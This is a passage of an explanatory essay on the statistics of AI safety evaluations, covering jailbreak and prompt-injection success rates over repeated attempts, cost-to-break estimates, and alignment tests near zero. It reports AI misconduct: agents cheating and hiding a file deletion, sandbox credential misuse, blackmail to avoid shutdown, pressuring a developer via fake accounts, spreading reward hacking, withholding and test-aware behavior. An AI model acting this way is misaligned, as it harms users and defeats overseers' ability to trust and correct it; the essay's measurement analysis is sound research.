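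The 0.470 is suspicious. A model with separate discriminations includes the equal-discrimination model as a special case, so its best fit to the visible results can't be worse. The published fit is far worse, which suggests that the fitting procedure missed the best setting. The drop from 0.470 to 0.258 therefore exaggerates the case for several abilities. Stewart and colleagues also compare 0.258 with 0.322, which is fairer, and the three-ability model still did better on all five random splits of the data.

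Much of the difference comes from the copyright items. Stewart and colleagues point out that whether a model recites a song lyric depends largely on whether it memorized the lyric in training. A small model can therefore pass because it doesn't know the words. A model that fails all 100 copyright items and nothing else scores 0.75 on HarmBench, the same as a model that refuses to recite lyrics but complies with half of the direct harmful requests.

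Without the copyright items, the two-ability model beat the one-ability model by only 0.015 (0.278 against 0.293), compared with 0.064 on the full set. The advantage appeared on all five splits, so it is probably real, though the one-ability model was of the same kind that had fitted badly before. One ability describes the remaining 298 items fairly well for most purposes.

This largely reconciles the two papers. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had 296 HarmBench items after cleaning, very close to 298, so they had probably left out copyright from the start. If so, their use of a single ability for HarmBench is a tolerable approximation, and a HELM Safety user could get much the same benefit by reporting copyright separately.

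The audit also found that a single score can create apparent differences between companies. Stewart and colleagues compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 from Anthropic. Among models matched on overall HarmBench ability, 13 items still favoured one company's models by more than chance would explain. Only one item did when they matched models separately within each kind of item. Stewart and colleagues acknowledge that matching this closely can also hide a real difference in how the companies train their models, so the result doesn't show that the two companies' models behave alike.

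The papers agree less on the form of the curve. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that a minimum pass rate for each item improved the fit only on HarmBench, and only by one of their two criteria. They suggested that lenient graders were passing some bad answers. In the audit, a minimum pass rate improved the fit when the statistical model included one ability but not when it included three, so it may have been compensating for the missing abilities.

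The preferred model in both papers gives each item its own discrimination, but equal discriminations scored better on BIC, a criterion that penalizes extra parameters heavily, for seven of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' eight benchmarks and in the audit's three-ability model. This choice affects adaptive testing, which selects highly discriminating items. With data from 81 or even 192 models, some of those items will seem highly discriminating only by chance.

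## Attack success rates near zero and the number of attempts

Most refusal tests score one answer to each prompt, but a person who wants the harmful answer can ask again. Someone who tries an attack with a 1 percent success rate a hundred times will probably succeed at least once, so the low rate is less reassuring than it looks.

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. When attempts are independent, k of them all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

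1 − (1 − p)^k.

| Success rate on one attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |

The number of attempts determines whether attack success rates fall near the floor or the ceiling. If two models have success rates of 0.1 and 1 percent for a single attempt, the difference between them grows from 0.9 percentage points to about 54 over 100 attempts. Over 10,000 attempts, an attacker would almost certainly succeed against both models, so the difference is again close to zero.

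### Why measured curves flatten early

The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. Suppose an attack works 10 percent of the time on one task out of ten and never on the other nine. The average success rate is 1 percent, but 100 attempts per task will break one task in ten, rather than the 63 percent the formula predicts. For a given average, differences between tasks always lower the curve, because the attacker spends many attempts on tasks that are already broken or cannot be broken.

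Published results on prompt injection follow this pattern. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or file, and an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) working for someone else may obey them. For the Claude Opus 4.5 system card (2025), Anthropic had the security firm Gray Swan test models with expert-written attacks that had worked on several models. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7 percent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 percent with ten and 63 percent with a hundred. Rates for rivals such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 went as high as 92 percent.

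| Attempts | Measured | Same chance everywhere | 63% of tasks vulnerable, 37% immune |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% | 34% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% | 63% |

The last column assumes that an attempt on a vulnerable task works 7.5 percent of the time. This mixture fits all three results, but others would too. If one in 10,000 attempts on the "immune" tasks actually succeeded, the score at 100 attempts would rise by less than half a point, so the test can't distinguish a safe task from one that is merely hard to break.

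Anthropic also uses Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan, and gives it 200 attempts at each scenario. The figures below come from the Opus 4.5 card, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, and the July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, which has the newest results. All are for models that reason before answering and have no extra safeguards.

| Model and setting | Success per attempt | Scenarios broken within 200 attempts | Prediction from the formula |
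|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5, coding | 17.7% | 70% | 100% |
| Opus 4.5, coding | 0.3% | 10% | 45% |
| Mythos Preview, computer use | 0.43% | 21% | 58% |
| Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 33% | 67% |
| Opus 5, computer use | 0.54% | 7% | 66% |

The attack success rate per attempt against Opus 5 is almost the same in coding and computer use, but Shade broke 13 of the 40 coding scenarios and only one of the 14 computer-use scenarios. All 15 successes in the 2,800 computer-use attempts (0.54 percent) came from that one scenario. A developer could fix that single weakness, while the coding failures are spread more widely.

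Attempts can also depend on each other, because people learn from failures and their chance of success may rise over time. An attacker who starts at 0.1 percent and doubles that chance every 20 attempts has a 46 percent chance of at least one success in 100 attempts, compared with 10 percent for one who learns nothing. Drawing repeatedly from a fixed collection of attacks does not measure this effect. Shade does learn, but for the coding test of Opus 5 it had trained on earlier models, so the result may understate what an attacker could do after studying Opus 5 itself.

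### How many attempts an attacker gets

Anthropic calls its own test deliberately permissive, since real attackers usually do not know the exact system they face, and each attempt adds to the risk of detection. If a defender catches and blocks the attacker with probability d after each failure, the attacker's chance of ever succeeding is

p/(p + (1 − p)d).

With p at 1 percent and d at 5 percent, this is 17 percent, however patient the attacker is. It would be higher for an attacker who can return under a new account.

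By contrast, an attacker who plants instructions on a popular web page makes one attempt against each of many agents. At a success rate of 0.2 percent, the attack would succeed about 200 times against 100,000 visiting agents. The relevant figure here is the one-attempt rate multiplied by the number of visiting agents.

### Gaps that open and close

On Gray Swan's benchmark from early 2026, the Opus 5 card gives these results:

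| Model | 1 attempt | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% |

With more attempts, the gap in attack success rate between Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol grows from 3 percentage points to 18. In log-odds, the gap shrinks only slightly, from 2.8 to 2.5, so the extra attempts mainly made an existing difference visible.

Attack success rates against weaker models run into a ceiling instead. In the computer-use test of the Opus 4.5 card, Shade succeeded against Sonnet 4.5 on 14.2 percent of single attempts when the model reasoned first and on 28.4 percent when it did not. When Shade had 200 attempts, its success rate was 85.7 percent in both cases. A reader who saw only the 200-attempt results would conclude that reasoning made no difference.

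A safeguard can also lower the success rate of single attempts without measurably lowering the rate over many attempts. In the Mythos Preview card, extra protections cut the one-attempt rate for Sonnet 4.6 with reasoning from 12 to 8 percent, while the share of scenarios broken within 200 attempts rose from 42.9 to 50 percent. With 14 scenarios, that rise is a single scenario and could easily be chance.

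Success rates per attempt and per scenario can also rank the same settings differently. In computer use, attacks on Opus 4.8 had a higher success rate per attempt with reasoning than without (7.1 against 6.2 percent), but Shade succeeded in fewer scenarios with reasoning (seven against nine). A difference of two scenarios is weak evidence of a real reversal.

Repeating poor attacks more times does not show how well a model resists better ones. Anthropic's automated browser attacks had almost stopped working on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Professional red-teamers, who attack systems to find their weaknesses, then targeted Opus 4.6 in more complex environments. They succeeded on 46 percent of attempts and at least once in 80 percent of environments.

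The same attacks succeeded against Mythos Preview in one of 148 environments, although Anthropic warns that they were designed to beat Opus 4.6. In the Opus 5 card's browser test, 29.7 percent of attempts against the later Mythos 5 succeeded without safeguards, compared with 0.93 percent against Sonnet 5. The order was reversed on Gray Swan's benchmark, where the attack success rate over 15 attempts was 2.6 percent for Mythos 5 and 5.9 percent for Sonnet 5. No browser attack succeeded against either model with Anthropic's strongest safeguards on, which puts that test back at its floor.

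Anthropic's system cards from different dates are as hard to compare as OpenAI's. Shade's attacks never succeeded against Opus 4.5 with reasoning in computer use, and Anthropic said it would develop stronger attacks. The Mythos Preview card later reported a one-attempt attack success rate of 17.8 percent for Opus 4.6. A stronger attacker, a less resistant model or both could explain the change. Gray Swan and Anthropic also corrected grading errors in the older benchmark, which changed scores that earlier cards had reported.

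VentureBeat compared safety documents from spring 2026 and found that only Anthropic's reported attack success rates for several numbers of attempts. OpenAI gave a single score on known attacks, and Google published no prompt injection benchmark. Anthropic's models have since improved further, according to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of the system card for those two models.

### OpenAI's worst-case score

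For a related reason, OpenAI replaced its jailbreak test in March 2026, with GPT-5.4 Thinking. The older test built on StrongREJECT, a benchmark that scores how useful a model's answers to forbidden requests are. The new test uses multi-turn conversations, based on red-teamers' work, in which the attacker can probe, adapt and escalate. Its metric is the "worst-case defender success rate".

A worst-case score is designed to reveal the one successful strategy that an average hides. If a model withstands each of 20 independent strategies 99 percent of the time, its average score is 99 percent, but it withstands all 20 only 82 percent of the time. This is the repeated-attempt formula, applied to the defender's success instead of the attacker's. Scoring the worst case moves the result away from the ceiling, but also makes it depend on the number of strategies. With 100 strategies, the same model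 would score 37 percent. OpenAI does not explain in the card whether its worst case covers strategies, turns or repeated conversations, so an outsider can't compare the score with another company's.

On the new test, OpenAI found a large improvement from GPT-5.1 Thinking to GPT-5.2 Thinking and a smaller one from GPT-5.2 Thinking to GPT-5.4 Thinking. Progress may have slowed, or the scores may be approaching the new test's maximum. OpenAI's prompt-injection tests in the same card have a more basic weakness, since they use held-out portions of the model's training data. OpenAI acknowledges that they do not measure resistance to new kinds of attack.

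### Comparing rates from different set-ups

Many papers report attack success rate as the share of goals that an attacker achieves, sometimes after hundreds of attempts, rather than the share of attacks that succeed. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that such rates can be compared only if the quantities they are meant to measure are worth comparing and each rate measures its quantity accurately.

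Chouldechova and colleagues' main example is a study that reported success rates against a Llama 2 model of 89 percent for its own attack and 31 percent for an established attack. The study sampled 392 responses to each request for the new attack but only one for the older attack. If each response has a 1 percent chance of being harmful, at least one of 392 will be harmful 98 percent of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues liken comparing the two rates to comparing three-year survival on one drug with two-year survival on another.

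They then repeated part of the study with 49 responses at each of 49 settings. Some settings had a higher temperature, which makes a model choose its words more randomly. As the temperature increased, the one-attempt rate stayed near 20 percent except at the highest temperatures, while the share of requests with at least one success rose steadily. Two invented cases show how this can happen. If 20 of 100 requests always succeed and the rest never do, the success rate is 20 percent whether each request is tried once or 49 times. If every request succeeds a fifth of the time, the one-attempt rate is also 20 percent, but almost all the requests succeed at least once in 49 attempts. Higher temperatures moved the model from something like the first case toward the second.

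Repeating a plain request is therefore a strong attack by itself. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unaltered requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times each at a high temperature and got a success rate of 83 percent. In an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreak methods, the best reached 88 percent on the same model with about 50 attempts, and most stayed below 60 percent. The two studies used different graders, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but if a new method can't beat simple repetition, its results don't show that it adds anything.

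In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on a small Llama 2 model. None of 50 harmful requests succeeded when they sent each one once. When they sent each request 100 times, half succeeded at least once, as graded by a language model on whether the answers were specific and convincing. If all 50 requests were equally likely to succeed, the chance per attempt would be about 0.7 percent, and a single round of 50 would show zero successes 70 percent of the time.

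The choice of grader also affected the results. Keyword matching, which counts any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a success, gave a success rate of 100 percent over the same 100 repetitions, though some of the answers were incoherent or off topic. More attempts give both the model and the grader more chances to make a mistake. If a grader wrongly flags 1 percent of safe answers, independently each time, a model that never fails will appear to fail on 63 percent of requests after 100 attempts at each.

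Nguyen and colleagues also found that the ranking of two attack methods reversed when both could draw the same number of responses per request. Against a model called Vicuna, the first method's success rate was 32 points higher than the second's when the first could draw up to 25 responses and the second only one. When both could draw five, the first method's rate was 50 points lower. The change also reduced the number of separate searches the first method could run, so the response limit may not explain the whole reversal. The exact gaps are uncertain because the test used only 50 requests.

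Comparing two systems' attack success rates can be unfair even when both face the same number of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues calculated an example in which attacks succeed half the time against each system, and the grader judges about 80 percent of each system's answers correctly. The measured success rates can still be 46 and 60 percent if the grader tends to miss harmful answers from one system and flag harmless answers from the other. Chouldechova and colleagues also examined ten supposedly forbidden requests about politics and found that only one clearly broke OpenAI's policy, so a high success rate on those requests is weak evidence about safety.

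### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

A developer whose model will answer billions of requests cannot test billions of them first. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used sets of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst result among up to 90,000 requests from the same source. Instead of recording a yes-or-no result for each request, they used its elicitation probability, the chance that the request produces a harmful answer on any one attempt. Two requests that both get refusals may have probabilities of one in a thousand and one in a billion, a difference that a single answer can't show.

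In most of their experiments, they calculated how likely the model was to write one particular harmful text. This takes a single pass through the model, so they did not need to sample thousands of answers. However, the model might give the same harmful information in other words, which this calculation would not count.

The researchers used extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with records such as the highest flood in a century, to forecast beyond the requests they tested. The method converts each probability p to the score −log(−log p), takes the ten highest scores, and fits a straight line between score and the logarithm of the number of requests. In an invented example with 1,000 requests, the tenth most dangerous has a probability of 0.01 percent and the most dangerous 0.1 percent. Their values of −log p are 9.2 and 6.9, so a tenfold increase in requests multiplies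 −log p by 0.75. Applying that factor once more gives a forecast of 0.6 percent for the worst of 10,000 requests, and applying it twice gives 2 percent for the worst of 100,000.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on four Claude models with requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Its forecast for the worst request was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It underestimated the danger in 72 percent of cases, compared with 34 percent for the new method.

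A forecast like this is useful for deciding whether a rare failure needs attention before release, but it is too rough to certify that a model is safe. It depends on ten data points, which another sample of requests could change, and it assumes that users will send the same kinds of requests as the testers. Attackers who study the model and invent new kinds of requests will violate that assumption.

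### The price of a first success

An evaluator can measure how many attempts, hours or dollars the first success takes, instead of counting successes in a fixed number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, an attacker needs 1/p attempts on average. A fall in p from 1 percent to 0.1 percent raises the average from 100 attempts to 1,000, and a fall to 0.01 percent raises it to 10,000. This measure has no upper limit, so it can keep showing progress when the success rate is already close to zero.

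*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, measures resistance to attack in dollars. FAR.AI ran several hundred thousand automated prompts against four models and estimated what an attacker using its tools would spend to find a "universal jailbreak", an attack that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain such as biology or cybersecurity. For Grok 4.5, the estimate was $58 across all domains and $24 for cybersecurity alone. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it was less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000.

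A price is easier to interpret than a percentage because readers can judge whether a likely attacker has $58 or $14,000. But the price can vary for the same model. FAR.AI assumed a low-effort attacker and found that expertise could increase the number of universal jailbreaks tenfold for some models. Some of the attacks used material from public forums, so a new post can lower the price of breaking a model that has not changed. The price also depends on the cutoff of three quarters, which excludes an attack that works on 70 percent of requests, although most people would consider that a serious failure.

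No single unit measures all the effort that goes into an attack. Hours of expert work capture skill and learning, but they vary from one expert to another. The number of queries is easier to reproduce. However, Nguyen and colleagues point out that two attacks with the same number of responses may need very different amounts of computation.

When no attack succeeds, the evaluator learns only that breaking the model costs more than the amount spent. FAR.AI's result for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is a lower bound, so it can't rank the two, even if one would cost $20,000 to break and the other $2 million. Recording $14,000 for both would wrongly imply that they cost the same to break, while leaving them out would understate the average cost across models. A median can still be calculated when some values are missing. If six of ten testers break a model within 40 hours and four never do, the median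 time is known but the average is not. If all ten fail, the test has reached a ceiling set by the testers' time and budget.

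## Misbehavior rates near zero in alignment tests

Models can also misbehave when nobody attacks them. For example, an AI agent may cheat on an ordinary task, get around a restriction or give its user a false report. Alignment tests measure how often this happens, and the best models now score near zero on many of them.

In November 2026, Anthropic tested whether its models would use credentials or files from outside a sandbox (a closed-off computing environment) that the testers had deliberately weakened. Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1 percent of scenarios, Claude Opus 5.5 in 3.3 percent and the older Claude Mythos 5 in 39 percent, according to the news site Help Net Security. The sample-size formula from the refusal tests implies that it would take far more scenarios to distinguish the two newer models from each other than to distinguish either from Mythos 5.

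| Rates compared | Runs needed per model |
|---|---|
| 39% and 3.1% | about 17 |
| 3.3% and 1.65% | about 1,400 |
| 3.3% and 3.1% | about 120,000 |

Even a very small test would reveal the drop from 39 percent. But with 1,000 runs per model, the two newer models would differ by two incidents, 31 against 33, and chance alone would usually produce a bigger gap.

For rare behavior, the formula simplifies to about 47/p runs per model to detect a halving of the misbehavior rate, where p is the old rate. Evaluators therefore need more runs to show further improvement as models get safer. Detecting a halving from 10 percent takes a few hundred runs per model, while detecting one from 0.01 percent takes 470,000.

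The 39 percent was somewhat surprising. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5 in June, it described the model's misaligned behavior as low and similar to that of Claude Opus 4.8, based on an automated assessment reported in its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Both results can be right, because a misbehavior rate depends on the situations tested as much as on the model.

### Cheating rates from 25 scenarios

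The security firm Gray Swan's public *Frontier Hazard Tracker* shows how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks in the firm's own tests. The rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

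GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1 percent, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 percent. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports cheating rates of 4.1 percent for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9 percent for Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

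Gray Swan runs each variant of a scenario five times. With one variant per scenario, there would be 125 runs, and Astra's 0.8 percent would be a single case of cheating. The actual number of runs must be larger, because Sol's 1.1 percent is not a multiple of 1/125. But extra runs of the same scenarios are of limited help. If a model always cheats in one scenario and never in another, repeating those two a hundred times does not show how it would behave in a third.

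The table therefore expresses each difference as a number of standard errors, calculated under two assumptions. The first is that 125 runs are independent. The second is that each model either always or never cheats in a given scenario, which leaves 25 independent results. Two standard errors is the usual threshold for a real difference.

| Models compared | Gap in points | 125 independent runs | 25 all-or-nothing scenarios |
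|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 | 3.3 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon | 7.2 | 2.8 | 1.3 |
| Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 10.6 | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen and Grok 4.7 | 32.3 | 5.7 | 2.5 |
| Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash | 11.9 | 1.9 | 0.9 |

Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash clearly cheat more than the other models in the table, whichever assumption holds. The gaps between the models in the middle are real only if runs of the same scenario vary a lot. These figures don't show that Astra cheats less than Sol, and they are only weak evidence that it cheats less than Fable 5.2. More variants would raise the numbers in the third column but not the fourth. Because all the models face the same scenarios, Gray Swan could also compare them scenario by scenario, which would probably detect smaller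 differences.

Faisal points out that OpenAI and Anthropic models have the seven lowest rates. That pattern is better evidence of a difference between companies than any single gap between rates near zero.

A low rate for one agent may not hold for a group. If 256 agents each cheat independently at Astra's rate of 0.8 percent, there is an 87 percent chance that at least one will cheat, and the others may see it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on 20,111 agents built from six frontier models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do so, and when the teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94 percent cheated too. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. A test of single agents would have measured a rate close to 2 percent.

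### The upper bound after zero failures

Sometimes a model never misbehaves in a test at all. Its true rate could still be above zero, and simple algebra gives a limit on how far above. A model with a true rate of p gets through n independent runs without a failure with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which that probability falls to 5 percent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n·log(1 − p) = log(0.05) ≈ −3

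p ≈ 3/n.

The last step uses the approximation log(1 − p) ≈ −p for small p. So after 100 clean runs, the rate is probably below 3 percent. A developer needs 30,000 clean runs to support a claim of less than one failure in 10,000. A single failure raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

In Anthropic's well-known blackmail test, from the 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment*, a model in charge of a company's email learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail the executive in 96 of 100 runs. Anthropic has since reported that newer Claude models never blackmail him in this test. If those results also rest on 100 runs per model, the rate has fallen from 96 percent to somewhere below 3 percent. But a model that blackmails once in 50 runs would still have a 13 percent chance of not doing so in 100 runs, and its result would then be the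 same as that of a model that never blackmails.

The 3 percent bound also applies only to the situation tested, so a hundred clean runs of one blackmail story limit the misbehavior rate only for that story. A hundred different stories, run once each without misbehavior, would give the same bound for the whole family of situations from which the evaluator drew them. The second result is far more useful for most purposes.

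### Who noticed, and out of how many

The 3/n bound assumes that the evaluator would have noticed any failure. If a monitor catches only half of failures, the bound doubles to 6/n. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) used a language model to search its test records for cheating, and calls the resulting rates lower-bound estimates because the monitor may miss cases. The US standards agency NIST similarly warns that the figures from its own search show what its tool detected and are not claims about how any model really behaves.

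The gap between detected and actual cheating can be large. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) cites a NIST audit that found cheating in 0.3 percent of the records from Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. Kouremetis examined each of 1,518 runs by 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. When the models had no instruction against cheating, 37.1 percent of successful runs involved it.

One of those percentages is a share of all records, and the other is a share of passes. On average, the models in the newer audit passed 41.5 percent of tasks and solved 26.1 percent honestly, so cheated passes made up 15.4 percent of runs. That is still about fifty times the earlier figure, although differences between the models and tasks must account for some of the gap. Telling the models that cheating would mean automatic failure reduced their tendency to cheat from 33.0 to 8.5 percent, but four models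 cheated more under such instructions.

The choice of denominator matters even more for serious, very rare events. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests, after a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found three by scanning about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have had internet access, a rate of 21 per million. It later searched 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found the same three plus a fourth, which it had already identified between the two searches. The rate in the wider search was about 8 per billion, roughly 2,500 times lower.

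The models had not become any safer between the two scans. Most of the 481 million transcripts probably gave them no chance to break into anything, so the first rate comes closer to answering what people want to know, which is how often a model does this when it can. (The wider search was still worth doing, because it found no further incidents as serious as these four.)

The same caution applies to rates measured during training. *Section 4a*, a summary of Anthropic's alignment assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model tried to get around network restrictions in about 0.05 percent of its training episodes and succeeded in about 0.01 percent, but many of the episodes in training may have given it no reason to try.

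### When the model suspects a test

All these calculations assume that a model's behavior in a test is representative of its behavior elsewhere. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, undermines that assumption because the model may behave well only when it thinks it is being tested.

Models now commonly suspect that they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a pre-release test in which, in 96 percent of episodes, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. In the same round of work, Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). OpenAI has the same problem and also checks its models in other ways, such as monitoring them during training and internal use, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI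 says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

How much this matters depends on what suspicion does to behavior. Suppose a model suspects a test in 96 percent of runs and misbehaves in 3.1 percent of all runs. (The two numbers come from different tests of Mythos 5.2, so the combination is hypothetical.)

| Effect of suspicion on misbehavior | Rate when the model suspects nothing |
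|---|---|
| None | 3.1% |
| Halves it | 6% |
| Cuts it to a tenth | 23% |
| Prevents it completely | 78% |

The observed score is the same in every row. The upper bound on the misbehavior rate after zero failures weakens in the same way. If a model passes 1,000 runs but suspects a test in 960 of them, only 40 show how it behaves when it doesn't suspect one. The upper bound for those runs is 3/40, or 7.5 percent, instead of 3/1,000, or 0.3 percent.

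The bottom row is an extreme case. A model can consider whether a situation is a test without believing that it is one, and believing it may not change how the model behaves. But the difference was large in one version of the blackmail study, in which Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to think about whether the scenario was real. The model resorted to blackmail in 55 percent of the runs in which it said the scenario was real, and in 6.5 percent of those in which it said the scenario was a test.

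Suspicion that a situation is simulated can also make behavior worse. During an AISI test in July 2026, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer into approving malicious code. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues advise against discarding such runs on the assumption that the model would have held back if it had thought the people were real, partly because Mythos 5 also attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people.

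So a low measured rate may understate or overstate the true rate, and the size of the error is hard to determine. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in this case, but that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. The improvement could come from better training or from the models' awareness of being evaluated, and the low rate alone is consistent with both.

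Measures of evaluation awareness disagree too, because they count different things:

- IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, from a think tank, cites AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified 80 percent of evaluations, up from 72 percent for its predecessor. Over the same step, the share of interactions in which the model disclosed its awareness fell from 11 to 2.3 percent. Someone who counted only disclosures would have concluded that the problem had almost gone away.
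- For Mythos Preview, Anthropic looked for unspoken suspicion and found it in about 29 percent of transcripts, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*.
- For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic reported 43 percent, against 36 percent for Opus 5.5 and 35 for Mythos 5.1. This figure counts only transcripts in which a judge linked the awareness to a concrete choice and gave it at least 6 on a scale of 1 to 10.

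The 96 percent figure also has a ceiling problem, since a successor that always wondered about tests could exceed it by only 4 points. A measure of how much awareness changes behavior would be more useful. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that the Mythos 5.2 system card gives no estimate of the direction or size of that effect. The complaint seems fair. Anthropic's own *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

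Stable scores become harder to interpret as models become more aware that they are being tested. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but showed more signs of evaluation awareness. Mowshowitz argues that the similar scores therefore indicate that alignment has worsened. That would follow if awareness improves behavior on tests, which is likely but cannot be established from the scores alone.

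Evaluators can try to make tests harder for models to recognize. AISI built a tool on top of Petri, an open-source testing program, to simulate realistic deployment. AISI also imitates the working environment inside an AI company to check whether models sabotage safety research, and it has tested early versions of Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 this way.

### Matched tasks and a reversed comparison

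Measuring real use avoids the problem of staged scenarios, but different groups of real tasks are rarely alike. OpenAI ran into this in a report on whether its models underperform at safety research. In real use, the rate of silent withholding, where a model holds something back without telling the user, was 0.25 percent in safety research and 0.11 percent in other work. The order reversed in a test with matched tasks, where models silently withheld something on 10 percent of rubric items (the separate points a grader checks) for safety research tasks and 16 percent for their counterparts.

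A difference in the mix of tasks could produce the first result without any bias against safety. Suppose a model withholds something in 0.1 percent of short tasks and 0.5 percent of long ones, whatever the subject. If 37.5 percent of safety tasks are long but only 2.5 percent of the others are, the overall rates would be exactly 0.25 percent for safety tasks and 0.11 percent for the others. Matching removes this kind of distortion by pairing each safety task with one of similar length and difficulty on another subject.

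The matched test also has higher rates, which makes differences cheaper to detect. Telling 10 from 16 percent takes about 490 items per group, while telling 0.25 from 0.11 percent takes about 14,000 cases. (Items from the same task tend to succeed or fail together, so the real requirement for the matched test is higher.)

The matched test is the better evidence on whether a model treats safety research worse than other work. It doesn't measure how often researchers will meet the problem, because it counts rubric items in tasks that somebody designed. It is also more exposed to evaluation awareness, because a model inclined to undermine safety research would have good reason to do its best work if it recognized the test.

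### Estimates from replayed conversations

Simulated deployment, which OpenAI used for its harassment estimates, is meant to combine realism with control. The new model rewrites the last reply in real conversations, which contain few of the artificial details that reveal a staged test.

The method works less well for agents. A chatbot needs only the preceding text to reply, but an agent may call a program or open a file, and the developer then has to make up the result. AIAIAI.FYI notes that inconsistent tool responses or data can reveal to the model that it is being tested, which would bring evaluation awareness back.

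Replaying only one step of a task also misses misconduct that takes several steps. For example, a new model might copy a password early in 1% of long tasks and use it later in half of those. If the older model never copied passwords, its records contain no task in which the new model could use a copied one. Replaying the last step of a million such records would show zero misuse, with an upper bound of 3 in a million, although the true rate is one task in 200. To find the problem, the developer has to let the new model carry out the whole task.

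When a better model arrives, users also give it longer tasks and more access, which conversations from before its release cannot include. This may not matter much for ordinary chat over a few months, but it matters more for a model sold mainly on its ability to work alone for a day.

Monitoring after release covers the new tasks but finds failures only after they have happened. In its September 2026 card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported that a class of incidents aimed at completing the user's task occurred in fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored completions. It found no sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) and no long-running strategic deception, though the finding of no deception depends on what the monitors can detect.

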